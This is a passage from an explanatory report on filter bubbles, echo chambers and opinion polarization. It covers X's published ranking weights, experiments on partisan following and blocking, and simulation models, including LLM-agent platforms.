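# Filter bubbles, lasting opinion polarization and the use of several platforms

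## Filter bubbles, echo chambers and the kinds of polarization

A filter bubble is the narrow range of content a person sees when an algorithm personalises what it shows them. The term dates from 2011, and politicians and journalists have since often blamed filter bubbles for splitting the public into opposed political camps. Researchers disagree about how common they are and how they affect opinion. Much of the research also covers only one platform, although hardly anyone uses just one, and a person whose views go unchallenged on one platform may find them challenged on another. Using other platforms might therefore undo a division that one platform sustains, or it might not be enough.

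In the simulations reported in *Social media battle for attention* (Somazzi, Ferro and colleagues, 2023), two opposed camps can persist even when everyone spends more than half their time on a platform that ignores opinion. For example, a user might spend forty minutes a day on a platform that shows her videos from anyone, whatever their opinions, few of them political, and twenty minutes on one that connects her mostly with people who share her views on immigration.

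Software makes the connections on both platforms. A recommender system is a program that chooses a few posts, videos or accounts to show a particular user from far more than anyone could look through, usually based on what that user did before. A feed is the running list of posts a user sees on opening an app. Some feeds put the newest post first, but large platforms tend to use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will click, reply, share or keep watching.

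Somazzi and colleagues used an opinion-dynamics model. In such a model, each person's opinion is a number (here negative for one side of an issue and positive for the other), and a rule determines how that number changes when people interact. A computer applies the rule repeatedly to many simulated people, and the researchers look at where the numbers settle.

Homophily is the tendency of similar people to be connected, and in this kind of model it has an adjustable strength, β. The chance that one user reaches another is proportional to the distance between their opinions raised to the power −β. At β = 0 the platform is neutral, meaning that it connects people without regard to opinion. At any β above 0 it is homophilic, meaning that it is more likely to connect people with similar opinions. At β = 2, a user whose opinion is twice as far from Ines's as another user's is a quarter as likely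 to reach her. Her time share, written ρ, is the fraction of her online time that she spends on a given platform, which is two thirds for the neutral one. Together the platforms form a multiplex network, in which the same people appear in several layers of links, one layer per platform. Ines has the same opinion in every layer.

### Filter bubble, echo chamber, selective exposure

The activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" as the title of a 2011 book. Pariser feared that personalisation would create "a unique universe of information for each of us" and wear away the common ground that public debate needs. According to Bruns, in *Simple Explanations in a Complex World*, the idea was mainly about search engines in 2011, and Pariser shifted it towards social media feeds in 2015. Several studies found that search engines gave very different users much the same results, which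 is evidence against the 2011 version. Bruns, a sceptic about the whole subject, regards the 2015 version as largely unproven.

The term "echo chamber" is older than "filter bubble". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought it into the debate in 2001 without defining it closely, and later writers have used it in different ways. In this report, it means a group whose members mostly meet views like their own, whatever the cause. The communication scholars Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella defined it more narrowly in 2008, as an enclosed media space that both magnifies messages and insulates them from rebuttal. Bruns is stricter still and uses the term only for enclosure so complete that no challenging idea gets in.

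The choice of definition can decide whether a study finds an echo chamber. Bruns cites a 2015 study by Williams and colleagues of Twitter users who argued about climate change. Users mostly followed and retweeted people on their own side, but the two sides also constantly addressed each other. This is an echo chamber under the loose definition but not under Bruns's, and Williams and colleagues reported both "echo chambers" and "open forums". Such disagreements are common enough that Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, compared how studies define and measure echo chambers to explain why they reach opposite conclusions about whether the phenomenon exists.

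Selective exposure is a person's own preference for content that agrees with them, which doesn't necessarily mean they avoid the other side. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a review of the social science, reports studies in which people leaned towards friendly sources without avoiding unfriendly ones. Highly committed partisans may even seek out their opponents, if only to attack them. Bruns describes one case in which visitors to the white supremacist site Stormfront were also keen readers of the *New York Times*.

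Each of the three can occur alone. Suppose Ines's video platform notices that she once watched a bread recipe to the end and from then on offers her nothing but baking. That is a filter bubble, but the other people who watch baking videos vote in every possible way, and she never expressed a wish to hear from people who agree with her. Now suppose she belongs to a group chat of cousins from one small town. Messages appear in the order in which people send them, nobody joined for political reasons, and everyone happens to vote the same way. That is an echo chamber with no algorithm and no selective exposure behind it. And if she prefers columnists she agrees with but watches the national evening news as well, she practises selective exposure outside any echo chamber. (Not everyone uses the words like this. The Reuters Institute treats a filter bubble as an echo chamber that ranking algorithms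 produce, and on that usage the baking case would not count.)

In practice, the causes are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same kind of feed. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey of computational methods, gives a formal test for selective exposure: the average political position of the content in a user's feed, μ, must lie within a small distance ε of the user's own belief, b, or ‖μ − b‖ < ε. A feed would pass whether Ines built it by following only allies or an algorithm assembled it while she did nothing. To find out who selected the content, someone has to change the algorithm and see whether the feed changes.

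Data from one platform also leave out what people see elsewhere. An observer who saw only Ines's twenty minutes would conclude that she lives among people who agree with her, and would miss the other forty. For this reason the Reuters Institute argues that no single-platform study can establish that anyone is in an echo chamber in Jamieson and Cappella's sense. The person's whole intake of news and opinion matters, and it is called a multi-source diet when it comes from several platforms or outlets. Most people in the countries with good data seem to have a fairly mixed diet, and British studies put the share of the public in partisan online news echo chambers at 6 to 8 percent.

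People who use several sources can still end up seeing a narrower range of views if they shift their time towards platforms whose users share their politics. This movement is called platform sorting. If it goes far enough, it produces an echo platform, where most active users lean the same way. Users of an echo platform would see few opposing views even if its algorithm were neutral, because few opponents would be left there.

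### Three things called polarization

Opinion polarization is the division of a population into two camps with opposed opinions on an issue. According to Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) in *Opinion dynamics*, it is highest when two equal groups hold opinions at opposite ends of the scale and lowest when everyone agrees, even on an extreme view. One of their measures is the standard deviation of opinions, scaled to run from 0 for full agreement to 1 for maximum polarization. Opinions spread evenly over the whole scale score about 0.58.

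Under this definition, a population can grow more extreme and less polarized at the same time. In one-sided radicalization, the whole population holds strong opinions of the same sign, and Somazzi and colleagues' simulations produce this under some settings. If the neutral platform broke up the two camps in Ines's world, she and everyone else might settle near the middle, or they might all end up with strong views on one side, which few people would welcome as a solution to polarization.

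Affective polarization is dislike of the other political side. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Two people with nearly identical views on tax can still feel contempt for each other's party.

In the United States, for example, one kind of polarization has risen while another has stayed the same. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to divide respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, into two clusters by their answers to 14 policy questions. The distance between the clusters' average answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22 in 1988 and hardly changed for twenty years. It then rose until 2020, and was 0.36 in 2024.

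Americans' dislike of the other party was already growing before 2008. According to the University of Arizona's *Affective Polarization*, the political scientists Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes had reported by 2012 that Americans' warmth towards their own party had held roughly steady over the decades while their dislike of the opposing one had grown. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports that, in live interviews for the same election survey, the average rating of the other party fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. So for two decades Americans cooled towards the other party while their policy views, at least on Young and colleagues' measure, moved no further apart.

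The University of Arizona puts the 2024 rating at 20.6, well below 26, probably because its figure includes people who filled in the survey themselves. They give ratings 6 to 8 points colder than people who answer an interviewer. A rating of 26 shows coolness, not necessarily hatred, and respondents may be thinking of party leaders more than their neighbours.

Opinion and feeling are also related. Bankert and Zingher (2026) found that, among strong partisans, the strength of people's views on issues helps predict who becomes most hostile to the other party. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024), in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, followed twelve wealthy countries over four decades. Affective polarization rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries and fell in six. Social media reached all twelve, so their arrival alone cannot explain the difference.

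Audience segregation is the degree to which each outlet or platform attracts people who lean one way rather than a mix of both sides. It can increase while the overall spread of opinion stays the same. In simulations by Somazzi and colleagues, users chose how to divide their time between platforms. Moderates and extremists drifted to different platforms, yet under some settings the overall spread of opinion barely changed. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) likewise describes platforms on which local groups become almost uniform before society as a whole has polarized.

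Much confusion in this field comes from treating evidence about one of these quantities as evidence about another. The models mostly track positions on an issue, and a simulated person like Ines has no feelings about the other camp. Many surveys and experiments use the thermometer, while studies of news consumption count who visits which outlet. An experiment that leaves thermometer ratings unchanged does not strictly contradict a model of opinions, though it may well make the model less interesting.

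### What a model can establish

In Somazzi and colleagues' model, a person who meets nobody drifts back to an opinion of zero. They chose this rule to isolate the influence of the network from other causes of division, such as identity politics, cognitive bias and economic inequality. Only contact between users can sustain disagreement in the model, so the simulation cannot show how much of a real country's division comes from platforms.

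A model like this can show that a mechanism is possible. Under its assumptions, connecting similar people is enough to keep two camps apart, which is a counterexample to the claim that a split must always dissolve if people spend most of their time on a neutral platform. Showing that the mechanism operates on real platforms is much harder. It takes evidence that these platforms match people by opinion as much as the model assumes, that people respond to each other roughly as its rule prescribes, and that opinions change when someone alters the matching. Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*, judge that most models in the field lack systematic checks against data and "rarely offer testable predictions". They point to exceptions, including one model whose developers compared it with behaviour on four platforms.

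Experiments on real feeds address the last of those requirements. *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) summarises experiments from the 2020 US election in which researchers changed what people saw on Facebook and Instagram and detected little change in political attitudes or affective polarization. Somazzi and colleagues reply that such experiments alter one platform while participants go on using others, which may keep their opinions in place. This reply is reasonable. A model cannot overturn an experiment, but it can suggest why a result might not carry over to other conditions. However, if the influence of other platforms can be used to explain away every unfavourable result on one of them, the theory becomes very hard to test until someone measures or changes what people see on all the platforms they use.

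The two claims under test are that recommendation and ties between similar people can keep opposed opinions apart, and that using several platforms can undo this. A model can support either claim, but only evidence about real users could show that these effects do occur. The second claim also depends on how much time people spend on the other platforms, what they see there, and how strongly the homophilic platform keeps opinions apart. For example, it could hold for Ines if she watches fifty minutes of neutral video a day but fail if she watches forty.

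## What engagement-based ranking selects

In Somazzi and colleagues' model, the homophilic platform connects Ines with people whose opinions are close to hers. The formula for engagement-based ranking contains no term for opinion, so whether a ranked feed shows her people who agree with her depends on what she reacts to. On Twitter, now X, researchers have found that the ranked feed favours angry posts and posts at odds with what users say they value, whereas the usual worry about filter bubbles rests on the assumption that people react most to posts they like.

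### From candidates to a feed

Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023, and X has released newer versions since, so its feed is the easiest to follow step by step.

When Ines opens the app, the software first gathers candidates, the posts it might show her. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) put the number at about 1,700 in the 2025 version. Some come from accounts she follows, and the rest are strangers' posts that the software finds using models of her interests and past interactions. Filters drop posts that are too old, already seen or flagged for safety.

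A machine-learning model then estimates how likely Ines is to respond to each candidate post in various ways. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the code that X released in August 2026, the model makes about sixty predictions per post. These include whether she will like it, reply, repost it, quote it with a comment of her own, or copy the link to send to someone, and whether she will press "not interested" or mute, block or report the author. The formula gives a post points for the chance that Ines will like it, not for the likes it already has.

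Next the software turns the predictions into one score. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write it as

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is the weight X has set for that action. Signs of annoyance, such as muting, have negative weights. A few adjustments follow. The software multiplies the score by 0.75 if Ines doesn't follow the author, for example, and marks down second and third posts by the same person. The highest scores go into the feed.

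Finally, the platform logs what Ines does. The log shapes the next predictions about her, and engineers can use records like hers to train later versions of the model. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop, because earlier recommendations partly determine the history the system uses to make new ones. If Ines replies to a post, the log records a reply, and the formula gives it the same weight whether she thanks the author or calls him a liar.

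Outsiders know least about how ranking models are trained. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann and other experts say that one of X's code releases is not very meaningful, because an AI model now chooses most of the feed and it is unclear what data the model was trained on.

### Three posts ranked by hand

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. The marketing agency Foreground Digital listed them all in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply or a quote 5, and a copied link 20. A block had a weight of −31.2, "not interested" −43.2, a mute −58.8 and a report −234.

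Suppose three posts could appear at the top of Ines's feed. In the first, a columnist she follows defends Ines's view of immigration. In the second, a baker she follows shares a bread recipe. In the third, a stranger writes that anyone with Ines's view of immigration can't have thought about it for five minutes. Ines doesn't want to see the stranger's post, but there is a one in ten chance that she would reply to tell him he is wrong. The probabilities are invented, and any action not in the table has a probability of zero.

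| Post | Like (0.5) | Repost (1) | Reply (5) | Copy link (20) | Not interested (−43.2) | Sum | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column she agrees with | 20% | 4% | 1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| Bread recipe | 10% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| Stranger's hostile post | 1% | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0.5% | 0.289 | 0.217 |

For the hostile post, the sum is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 5 − 0.005 × 43.2 = 0.289. The discount for strangers lowers it to 0.217, but the post still ranks first, even though Ines is twenty times as likely to like the column. A large chance of one action can make up for a small chance of all the others, a property Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. Under the August weights, one percentage point of reply probability adds as much to the score as ten points of like probability. Under the 2023 weights, it added as much as 27 points.

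Small changes would erase the hostile post's lead. If the chance that she presses "not interested" rose from 0.5 to about 0.7 percent, the column would overtake it. A one-in-a-thousand chance that she reports it would take 0.234 off the sum and put it last. X may also stop such a post before it reaches her. Mick, who reads each release of the code, writes in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a post X labels as insulting people never appears in the ranked feeds of users who don't follow its author. So the formula favours posts that annoy people enough to make them answer without making them complain, rather than the most offensive posts.

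Changes in the weights can also change which post ranks higher. Mick reports that by early December 2026 the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had changed to −55.72. If the other weights in the example stayed the same, the column now wins narrowly, by 0.176 to 0.171. The column would also have won in August if Ines and the columnist followed each other, because X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by mutual follows. That raises the reply weight to 20 and the column's score to 0.297. The formula can therefore favour a stranger's provocation or a friend's agreement, depending on small probabilities and on who follows whom.

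The published weights are limited evidence of what X values. They partly compensate for how rare each action is, so a weight of 20 for copying a link and 0.5 for a like doesn't mean that X values a copied link forty times as much. Platforms also tend to change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted of the 2023 release. And outsiders can't confirm that X runs the code it published. In the 2025 version, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the working feed depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out.

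It is also unclear how often hostility draws replies. Li and Gao analysed 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election and found that those with angry or disgusted language got, if anything, a slightly larger share of their engagement from reposts. They treat a reply as a sign of thought, since it takes reading and writing, and propose marking down posts that the model expects to draw few replies and quotes. In their simulation, this cut the share of exposure going to low-credibility sources by up to about 8 percent. In Ines's feed, it would favour the hostile post over the column. But Li and Gao counted reactions from everybody, and allies probably supply most of the reposts, so their analysis doesn't show how opponents respond to an angry post, which is the question here.

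### What researchers found in real feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the engagement-ranked feeds of 806 American Twitter users with what the same users would have seen if the newest posts came first. They collected both feeds at the same time in February 2023 and asked the users about the tweets. The ranked feed contained more emotional tweets and more hostility towards a political out-group, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that group. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked.

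This is evidence against the idea that ranking gives people what they want, but it doesn't show whose posts they were seeing. A tweet that makes a Democrat feel worse about Republicans might be a Republican's insult or another Democrat's attack on Republicans, and the second kind would fit in an echo chamber.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*. Because about three quarters of the participants leaned left, they matched the 188 who leaned right with 188 similar participants on the left. They then linked any two people whose feeds contained the same account, and measured how concentrated these links were within parties. A score of 0 means that party makes no difference, and 1 means that every link is between people of the same party. The newest-first feeds scored 0.15 and the ranked feeds 0.06, so ranking made the feeds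 of the two parties slightly more alike.

The ranked feeds drew on about 11,800 accounts, against 22,900 for the newest-first feeds. Elon Musk, who owned the platform, appeared in 179 of the 376 ranked feeds and 94 of the newest-first feeds. The *New York Times*, the Associated Press, CNN, the *Washington Post* and the BBC were all among the ten accounts that reached the most people in the newest-first feeds, but none of them was in the ranked top ten. A ranked feed like this is a filter bubble in that it offers a smaller range of accounts, but the people inside it don't all share a party.

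Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 X users on a standard list of 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. They scored the posts in each person's ranked "For You" feed and "Following" feed on the same list. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in the ranked feed than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). The study also found that users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with, and hostile posts depend on that engagement to rank highly.

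Part of the gap between the two feeds might arise because people choose whom they follow, so any feed that adds strangers is likely to match their values less well, even if it picks the strangers at random. The result on engagement makes this kind of explanation less likely to account for the whole gap, though it doesn't rule it out. Values can also clash without political disagreement. For example, a post that celebrates luxury could offend a user who votes the same way as its author.

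Party does seem to matter, however. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the effect in Epstein and colleagues' data was stronger for people who called themselves Democrats, and that the reason was unclear. Morosini and colleagues' audit suggests a possible reason. In the weeks after the November 2024 election, they used AI agents to run 1,120 X accounts. Each agent had one of 14 personas, which the researchers built from census data and a survey of political types. The agents could like posts, follow authors, read replies or ignore what they saw, and they saw more than 200,000 posts in the ranked and newest-first feeds.

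The ranked feed contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the newest-first one. It showed left-leaning agents more posts from the other side, while right-leaning agents saw more from their own side and fewer from the other. The agents never wrote a post, so their own angry replies can't have caused these differences. The algorithm may have predicted their engagement from what other users with similar histories had done.

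Efstratiou and colleagues had already found that right-leaning accounts gained visibility in 2023, whichever party the user belonged to. The advantage disappeared once they controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it, and whether it had a verification badge. If these factors explain the advantage, Democrats would see more hostile posts from opponents because the accounts the system promotes happen to lean right, without any rule about party in the code. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on correlations, and the platform has changed considerably since then.

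All of these studies are about one platform, under an owner who was also its most prominent user. Other platforms may differ. Li and Gao cite a 2023 study of Facebook during the 2020 election, by González-Bailón and colleagues, which found that audiences for political news were segregated by ideology, more so on one side than the other. So it would be wrong to conclude that ranked feeds in general show people the other side rather than their own.

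An obvious remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want to see. Milli and colleagues tried this with their data, aware that people might still choose divisive posts on reflection. Angry, partisan and hostile tweets became less common, but the feed may also have tilted towards tweets that users already agreed with. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let users set weights on the values they wanted in their feeds, in experiments with 141 and 250 people. The resulting feeds matched the users' values and differed greatly from the engagement-ranked ones. Epstein says that this kind of re-ranking could do little more than echo a person's tastes. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore be more likely than engagement-based ranking to produce the agreeable feeds that critics of engagement-based ranking have long feared.

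### What ranking teaches authors

Ranking also affects what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from a ranked feed which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. This would help explain why experiments on attitudes get mixed results even though ranking does damage. If researchers switch some users to a newest-first feed, those users still read posts by people who have spent years learning what the ranked feed promotes.

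Clementson's piece is a commentary, and there is less evidence that authors adapt to the ranking than that they have an incentive to. Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts with more agitating posts gained reach, and X later added to the incentive by paying some authors. Some authors do study the formula. Two days after X released its weights, Foreground Digital was advising people to write posts that readers would forward and, above all, to avoid being muted. Mick gives readers a similar list of what gains and loses points with each new version.

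X responded in November 2026 by adding labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says predicted replies to a post with the reply label no longer count towards the post's score, but Mick couldn't confirm that this change was in effect. The reply label is for posts that fish for replies, so an author who has learned to provoke replies without asking for them might well avoid it.

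The effect on supply can also reach neutral platforms, since they can only pass on what people post. If people learn their style on a platform that rewards provocation and post the same things everywhere, some of that provocation will appear in the forty minutes Ines spends on a neutral platform. How much carries over is an open question, and the opinion models used for her example leave it out.

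### Isolation and provocation need different models

A ranked feed can narrow Ines's contacts until she rarely meets an opponent, or it can show her the most irritating posts from her opponents. In Somazzi and colleagues' model, any homophily strength β above 0 produces the first kind of feed, while the second would need a β below 0. At β = −1, a user whose opinion is twice as far from hers would be twice as likely to reach her.

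A negative β alone wouldn't be enough to represent provocation, though. If people move towards whoever reaches them, a feed full of opponents should bring the camps together, which few readers of such feeds would expect. A model also needs some rule by which hostile contact can push people further apart.

The choice also changes how a second, neutral platform affects her. Suppose half of the people who post about immigration disagree with Ines, and she sees posts at the same rate everywhere. On the neutral platform, where she spends two thirds of her time, half of the posts she sees about immigration come from opponents. If the other platform isolates her by showing her only 10 percent from opponents, her overall share is about 37 percent, and the neutral platform helps by giving her far more contact with them. If the other platform provokes her by showing her 70 percent from opponents, her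 overall share is about 57 percent, and the neutral platform helps by reducing that contact.

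## How ties between similar people separate opinions

The accounts Ines follows limit what a ranking formula can show her. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 study of Facebook in which users' friend networks filtered much of the political content before ranking filtered it again. The links between users, called ties, make up a follow network, which is segregated when most ties join people on the same side of politics.

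People follow others who resemble them and drop or block those who don't, so similar people end up connected even without an algorithm. Platform algorithms add to this by suggesting contacts, often friends of friends, whom people then accept.

### Following and blocking strangers

Americans on social media are mostly connected to people who vote as they do, but that doesn't prove that they choose contacts by party. They might choose people of their own age or town who happen to vote the same way, or the platform might mainly suggest people from their own party. To test the effect of party alone, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, created eight human-looking Twitter accounts whose descriptions differed only in which party they supported and how strongly. Each account also retweeted posts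 from its own side. The researchers then had the accounts follow 842 users, choosing at random which kind of account followed each user.

In an experiment on Twitter, users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account that shared their party. The gap was 9.3 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 14 and 5 percent. Democrats and Republicans favoured their own side equally, and how strongly the account supported its party made no clear difference. The researchers had planned to reach 6,000 users in two weeks, but Twitter stopped their accounts from following anyone else after two days. All the users had retweeted MSNBC or Fox News, so they probably cared more about politics than most people on Twitter.

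Other researchers have since repeated the result, including in Brazil. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2024) reports two more Twitter experiments, with about 2,000 and 4,000 users, the larger of which included politically neutral accounts. The reported gaps imply that users in the larger experiment followed back about 17 percent of allies, 12 percent of neutral accounts and 4 or 5 percent of opponents. Avoiding opponents therefore mattered slightly more than favouring allies.

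Users also blocked opponents more often than other accounts. In the smaller experiment, they were 12 times as likely to block an opponent as an ally, and in the larger one, they were about four times as likely to block an opponent as a neutral account. Only about 6 to 9 percent of users blocked an opponent who followed them. Blocking cuts contact more thoroughly than ignoring someone, because neither person's posts reach the other. Democrats blocked opponents more often than Republicans did, but this difference shrank in a survey where the accounts had posted nothing, so the Republican accounts' retweets may explain much of it.

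People can also be less likely to talk to each other when they have no existing tie. In the survey experiments in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (2025), people were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to say they would reply to a correction if they already had a social connection with the person who made it. Sharing a political party with that person made no clear difference.

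Existing follow lists are more lopsided than the experiments would suggest. Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, examined a random sample of 1.5 million users from 2016 to 2019. Sixty percent followed no politicians, pundits or news organizations. The others followed accounts on their own side over opposing accounts by 90 to 10. If people met allies and opponents equally often and followed allies three times as readily, the split would be about 75 to 25. Politicians and pundits are more openly partisan than most strangers, which may explain some of the difference. People probably also don't meet allies and opponents equally often, and suggested contacts affect whom they meet.

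### Suggesting friends of friends

*Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) models how opinions change when a platform suggests people who already share many friends with a user, regardless of opinion. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) includes this rule as a special case of a broader model, with equations that show how the rule works.

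In each round, every user in turn receives one suggestion. The software gives each person she has no tie with a weight:

weight = (m(1 − 2ε) + ε)^η

Here m is the number of friends they have in common, ε is a small noise term that gives even strangers a chance of being drawn, and η sets how strongly the software favours shared friends. The software draws one person at random, with probability proportional to the weights. The user always accepts and drops one of her existing ties at random, because her attention is limited.

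Suppose ε is 0.01, and Ines shares six friends with a former classmate, two with a neighbour and none with a stranger across the country. The classmate is three times as likely as the neighbour to come up at η = 1 and nine times as likely at η = 2. The stranger comes up only because of the noise, so the classmate is about 590 times as likely as the stranger to come up at η = 1 and about 350,000 times as likely at η = 2.

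Once everyone has had a turn, all users change their opinions at the same moment:

new opinion = 0.99 × old opinion + 0.1 × average over friends of tanh(0.3 × friend's opinion)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, so friends with stronger opinions have more influence, but only up to a limit. The 0.99 makes opinions fade towards zero when there is no contact, as in Somazzi and colleagues' model. Together these numbers keep every opinion between −10 and 10.

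Opinions can separate even when the software suggests new ties without considering opinions. Each new tie to a friend of a friend makes a group tighter, so the next suggestion is more likely to come from inside it. When ties to outsiders are dropped at random, the software rarely replaces them. Members of a group pull one another towards a common opinion, and with little contact between groups, different groups can settle on opposite sides. In a summary for the University of Amsterdam, Santos and colleagues describe the result as tight-knit communities that can sustain diverging opinions.

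Two groups can keep opposing opinions while still in contact. Suppose two equal camps hold opinions +x and −x, and each person has a share f of her friends in her own camp. Each opponent cancels the pull of one ally, which leaves a pull of 0.1 × (2f − 1) × tanh(0.3x) away from zero. To hold the camp in place, this pull must match the 1 percent of x that fades each round. If 90 percent of friends are in the same camp, the pull and the fading balance at an opinion of about 7.9. At 60 percent, they balance only at zero. The camps are stable only if f is above roughly 73 percent. Below that, any small imbalance carries the whole population to one side, which is one-sided radicalization.

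A three-to-one preference for allies gives 75 percent, just enough to keep the camps apart. But that is partly luck, because the researchers chose the numbers in the equation and did not measure them in real people. The 0.3 stands for how controversial the issue is. If it were 0.2, the threshold would rise to about 81 percent, and the same preference would no longer be enough. (The calculation also holds the ties fixed, while in the full model they keep changing.)

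Dantas Franco and colleagues compared friend suggestions based on shared friends with suggestions based on similar opinions. Both could split the population if the software favoured similarity strongly enough, but suggestions based on opinion needed a weaker preference to do so and produced greater polarization. Suggestions based on shared friends broke the network into more separate pieces and left the population as a whole leaning to one side. When the software strongly favoured similar opinions, giving shared friends a little weight kept the network in one piece and opinions moderate. This may be because even one friend with an opposing view makes that friend's friends likely suggestions, whatever they think. A platform that stopped using shared friends might therefore worsen polarization if it relied more on similar interests.

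Suggesting friends of friends also increases polarization under a different rule for changing opinions. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) used an adaptive voter model, in which people either adopt a contact's opinion or replace the contact. When people could find new contacts only among friends of friends, the population became more polarized than when they could connect with anyone who agreed with them. It also broke into many small groups, whereas it usually split into two when people could connect with anyone who agreed.

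Neither model has much direct support from real platforms. In Santos and colleagues' model, users accept every suggestion and drop ties regardless of opinion, whereas the people in Martel and colleagues' experiments were selective about both following and blocking. *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (2021) describes a more realistic rule, under which users are more likely to drop ties to people they disagree with, except for a few permanent ties, such as those to family and co-workers. *Consensus or conflict?* (2026), a review of research on recommender systems, found the most direct evidence for effects on what people see, and much less for effects on their relationships.

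### Five hundred simulated users

People can also sort themselves without suggested contacts. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small platform with 500 users, each played by a large language model, a program that generates text. They took each user's age, party, religion and interests from the American National Election Studies and had a model expand them into a biography. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. The program chose based on the user's biography and recent posts.

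The E–I index measures segregation as the number of ties between parties minus the number within parties, divided by the total. It runs from −1, when every tie is within a party, to 1, when every tie is between parties. The average over five runs was −0.84, so about 92 percent of ties joined people of the same party.

Larooij and Törnberg describe the parties as separating without recommendation algorithms, but their basic platform used a simple one. Half of each ten-post timeline came from accounts the user followed, and the other half was strangers' posts with many reposts. Better evidence comes from a version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order. Ties there were no less partisan, so ranking by popularity did not separate the parties on this platform.

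That was one of six remedies they tried, each in a stronger form than a commercial platform would be likely to accept:

| Version of the platform | Followers of the most-followed user | Ties between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Basic platform | 203 | about 8% |
| Strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | no increase |
| Less visibility for much-reposted posts | 132 | no measurable change |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | little change |
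| More posts that show empathy and reasoning | 168 | about 13% |
| Repost and follower counts hidden | 190 | little change |
| Biographies hidden when users decide whom to follow | 192 | little change |

Promoting empathy and reasoning did best, but one of the five runs of the basic platform also reached 13 percent, so the gain is uncertain. This approach also concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts. Showing posts in chronological order spread attention much more equally, but it strengthened the link between being extreme and having followers. Showing users more posts from the other party changed little, because users kept engaging with their own side.

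Larooij and Törnberg blame a loop between reposting and following. Users discover new accounts through reposts by people they already follow, so partisan reposts lead to partisan ties, which bring more partisan reposts. Real users' responses to their followers could strengthen the loop. In *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, Marie and Petersen (2025) found that partisans shared political news they agreed with when they expected like-minded followers to approve, and held back to avoid upsetting followers who disagreed. As Ines loses followers from the other side, she has less reason to hold back.

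It is harder to say whether language models are good stand-ins for people. They may carry biases from their training, nobody can fully explain their choices, and such simulations are hard to check against data. A model told it is a 60-year-old Republican may act out a stereotype. The 92 percent is well above the roughly 75 percent that the experiments with strangers imply, though the loop could account for some of the gap. Larooij and Törnberg used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for the main results, and two other models gave the same general pattern. That makes it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of one model, but different models could share stereotypes.

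Some evidence supports the method. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated 13,835 users with language models and compared the effect of adding verified news to their feeds with the results of a similar study of people. The effects went in the same direction. But the simulation tested whether users engage with news over 20 steps, so it is weak evidence of whom they would choose to follow over thousands of steps.

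### When ranking uses the follow network

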